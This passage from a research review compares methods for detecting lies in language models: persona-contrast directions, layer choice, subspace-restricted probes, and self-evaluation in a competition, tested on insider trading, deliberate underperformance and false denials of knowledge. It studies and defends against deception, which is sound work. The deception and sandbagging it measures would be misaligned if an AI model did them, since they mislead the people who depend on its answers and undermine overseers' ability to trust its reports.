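More varied questions didn't help the persona contrast either. Al Zami and colleagues expanded the set of questions that the roles answer from 30, all asking for workplace advice, to 150 on many topics and kinds of deception. On Llama, the contrast's mean score was 0.899 with the original set and 0.881 with the larger one, while a contrast built from ten of the original questions reached 0.911. The larger set raised the score on the convincing game by 0.056 but lowered it on HP-KR by 0.134.

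Most of the drop on HP-KR came from adding questions that an honest role truthfully answers with "I don't know". These answers put more denials on the honest side of the contrast, so the direction should respond less to denial alone. Because a probe can do well on HP-KR just by recognizing denials, the lower score may be a poor measure of how the extra questions affected lie detection.

### Layer and role-play quality

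The layer can matter more than the kind of detector. On Gemma, which has 62 layers, the extended contrast's transfer score is 0.425 at layer 28, 0.921 at layer 31 and 0.832 at layer 34, while the single-dataset probes stay between 0.700 and 0.746. The comparison used the middle layer, 31, and the contrast would have clearly lost at layer 28. Fixing the layer in advance prevents researchers from picking a favourable one, but the fixed layer may still favour one method by chance. Across 16 depths, the contrast beats the single-dataset probes at all 16 on Llama, but at only 9 on Mistral, 7 on Gemma and 6 on Qwen.

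The performance of supervised probes also depends on the layer. On Mistral, moving Moustafa and colleagues' logistic regression probe from 20% to 66% of the model's depth raised its score from 0.76 to 0.84 on the convincing game but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on the harm-pressure choice dataset. Researchers can use labels to detect such a problem only for familiar kinds of lies.

Al Zami and colleagues also tried averaging each detector's scores over all 16 depths on Llama, which limits the effect of a very bad layer but loses the benefit of using only the best one. Averaging raised the base probe's mean AUROC from 0.778 to 0.807, but every zero-label direction had a lower mean AUROC than it did at the middle layer.

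Poor role-play seemed a likely reason for the failure on Qwen, but improving it raised the contrast's transfer only from 0.453 to 0.469, still well below the probes' 0.559. The researchers moved the role description from the system prompt to the user's message and told Qwen to stay in character, which raised the share of replies fully in character from 28% to 69%, the same as Llama's. Better role-play did help somewhat outside HP-KR, where the contrast's transfer rose from 0.627 to 0.674. Why the direction inverts on Qwen's false denials remains unexplained.

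### Restricting the probe to a subspace

A zero-label direction, such as one from a persona contrast, may also transfer well because it can't overfit to training labels. A supervised probe is fitted to thousands of activation entries and can use any that happen to predict those labels. Limiting the directions the probe may use can give it some of the same protection.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for labelled role-playing replies and tested them on three other kinds of deception that were out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data. They computed the 100 principal components along which the role-playing activations varied most, then looked for a small set of these on which a probe trained on role-playing would also work for the other kinds of deception.

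One method chose components by greedy search. It started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled target replies, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe's weights came only from role-playing data, but the choice of components used target labels. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the target.

The other method used no target data. For each component, a language model read the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring replies, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would generalize. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs.

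| Probe | Insider trading | Deliberate underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on target labels, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap between the first and third rows for insider trading, but only 25% for deliberate underperformance. On the third target, a follow-up question about insider trading, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. Choosing components by the weight the role-playing probe gave them was no better than using all the activations, so the probe's weights don't show which parts of it will transfer.

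The probe in the third row had almost the same AUROC as the one trained on target labels, though its weights came from another setting. This suggests that the original probe failed mainly because it used the wrong directions. The evidence comes from one small model and one training set, and only the 19-component version could be used without target labels.

Al Zami and colleagues obtained a similar result by restricting single-dataset probes to the first three principal components of their extended set of persona vectors. The probes' transfer rose from 0.732 to 0.866 on Llama and from 0.746 to 0.874 on Gemma, but fell slightly on Mistral and Qwen. With three components from the original published roles, transfer on Llama was only 0.639, so restricting the probe helps only if the subspace is good. In a good subspace, a supervised probe gains much of the persona contrast's advantage over ordinary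 probes, so that advantage doesn't come simply from avoiding labels.

### Asking the model

The best entries in Aletheia's Quest did more than read activations. The winner of the white-box track had the suspect model judge its own transcript and used that judgement as the score. This method's mean AUROC on the eight datasets was 0.868, compared with 0.784 for the base probe and 0.705 for the extended contrast. Such a method can be zero-label, because prompting a model and reading its answer requires no labelled lies, although researchers may use labels to choose the prompt's wording.

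Self-evaluation results depend heavily on how the model is asked. The competition's self-evaluation baseline was close to chance. EleutherAI instead showed the model its conversation as a third-party audit, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". This worked very well on Qwen 3.5 27B when the prompt presented the conversation as another model's, but not on the Gemma and Nemotron models. EleutherAI's final white-box entry combined self-evaluation with its black-box judge and occasionally used one probe. It reached 0.945 on the validation data, against 0.926 for the black-box entry, so access to the suspect model's internals added little in this comparison.

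A follow-up question can also make a detector worse. When Al Zami and colleagues asked Llama whether its last reply was deceptive and filled in the answer "No", the extended contrast's mean AUROC at layer 20 fell from 0.887 on the reply itself to 0.552 on the word "No". On insider trading, it fell from 0.990 to 0.173. With the did-you-lie probe, the model generates its own answer and the probe trains on activations from such answers, and both differences may matter.

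Questioning may succeed partly for reasons unrelated to the suspect model's internal state. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly in all five attempts and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired every question with the same scripted denial of knowledge. Three judge models without access to Gemma's activations separated the false denials from the honest ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82, because models tend to answer the same questions correctly.

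The knowledge direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identically worded denials, but this isn't directly comparable to the text-only estimate because the models and questions differ. A detector that reads activations should still have to beat this kind of estimate on the same questions before anyone attributes its score to the suspect model's own knowledge.
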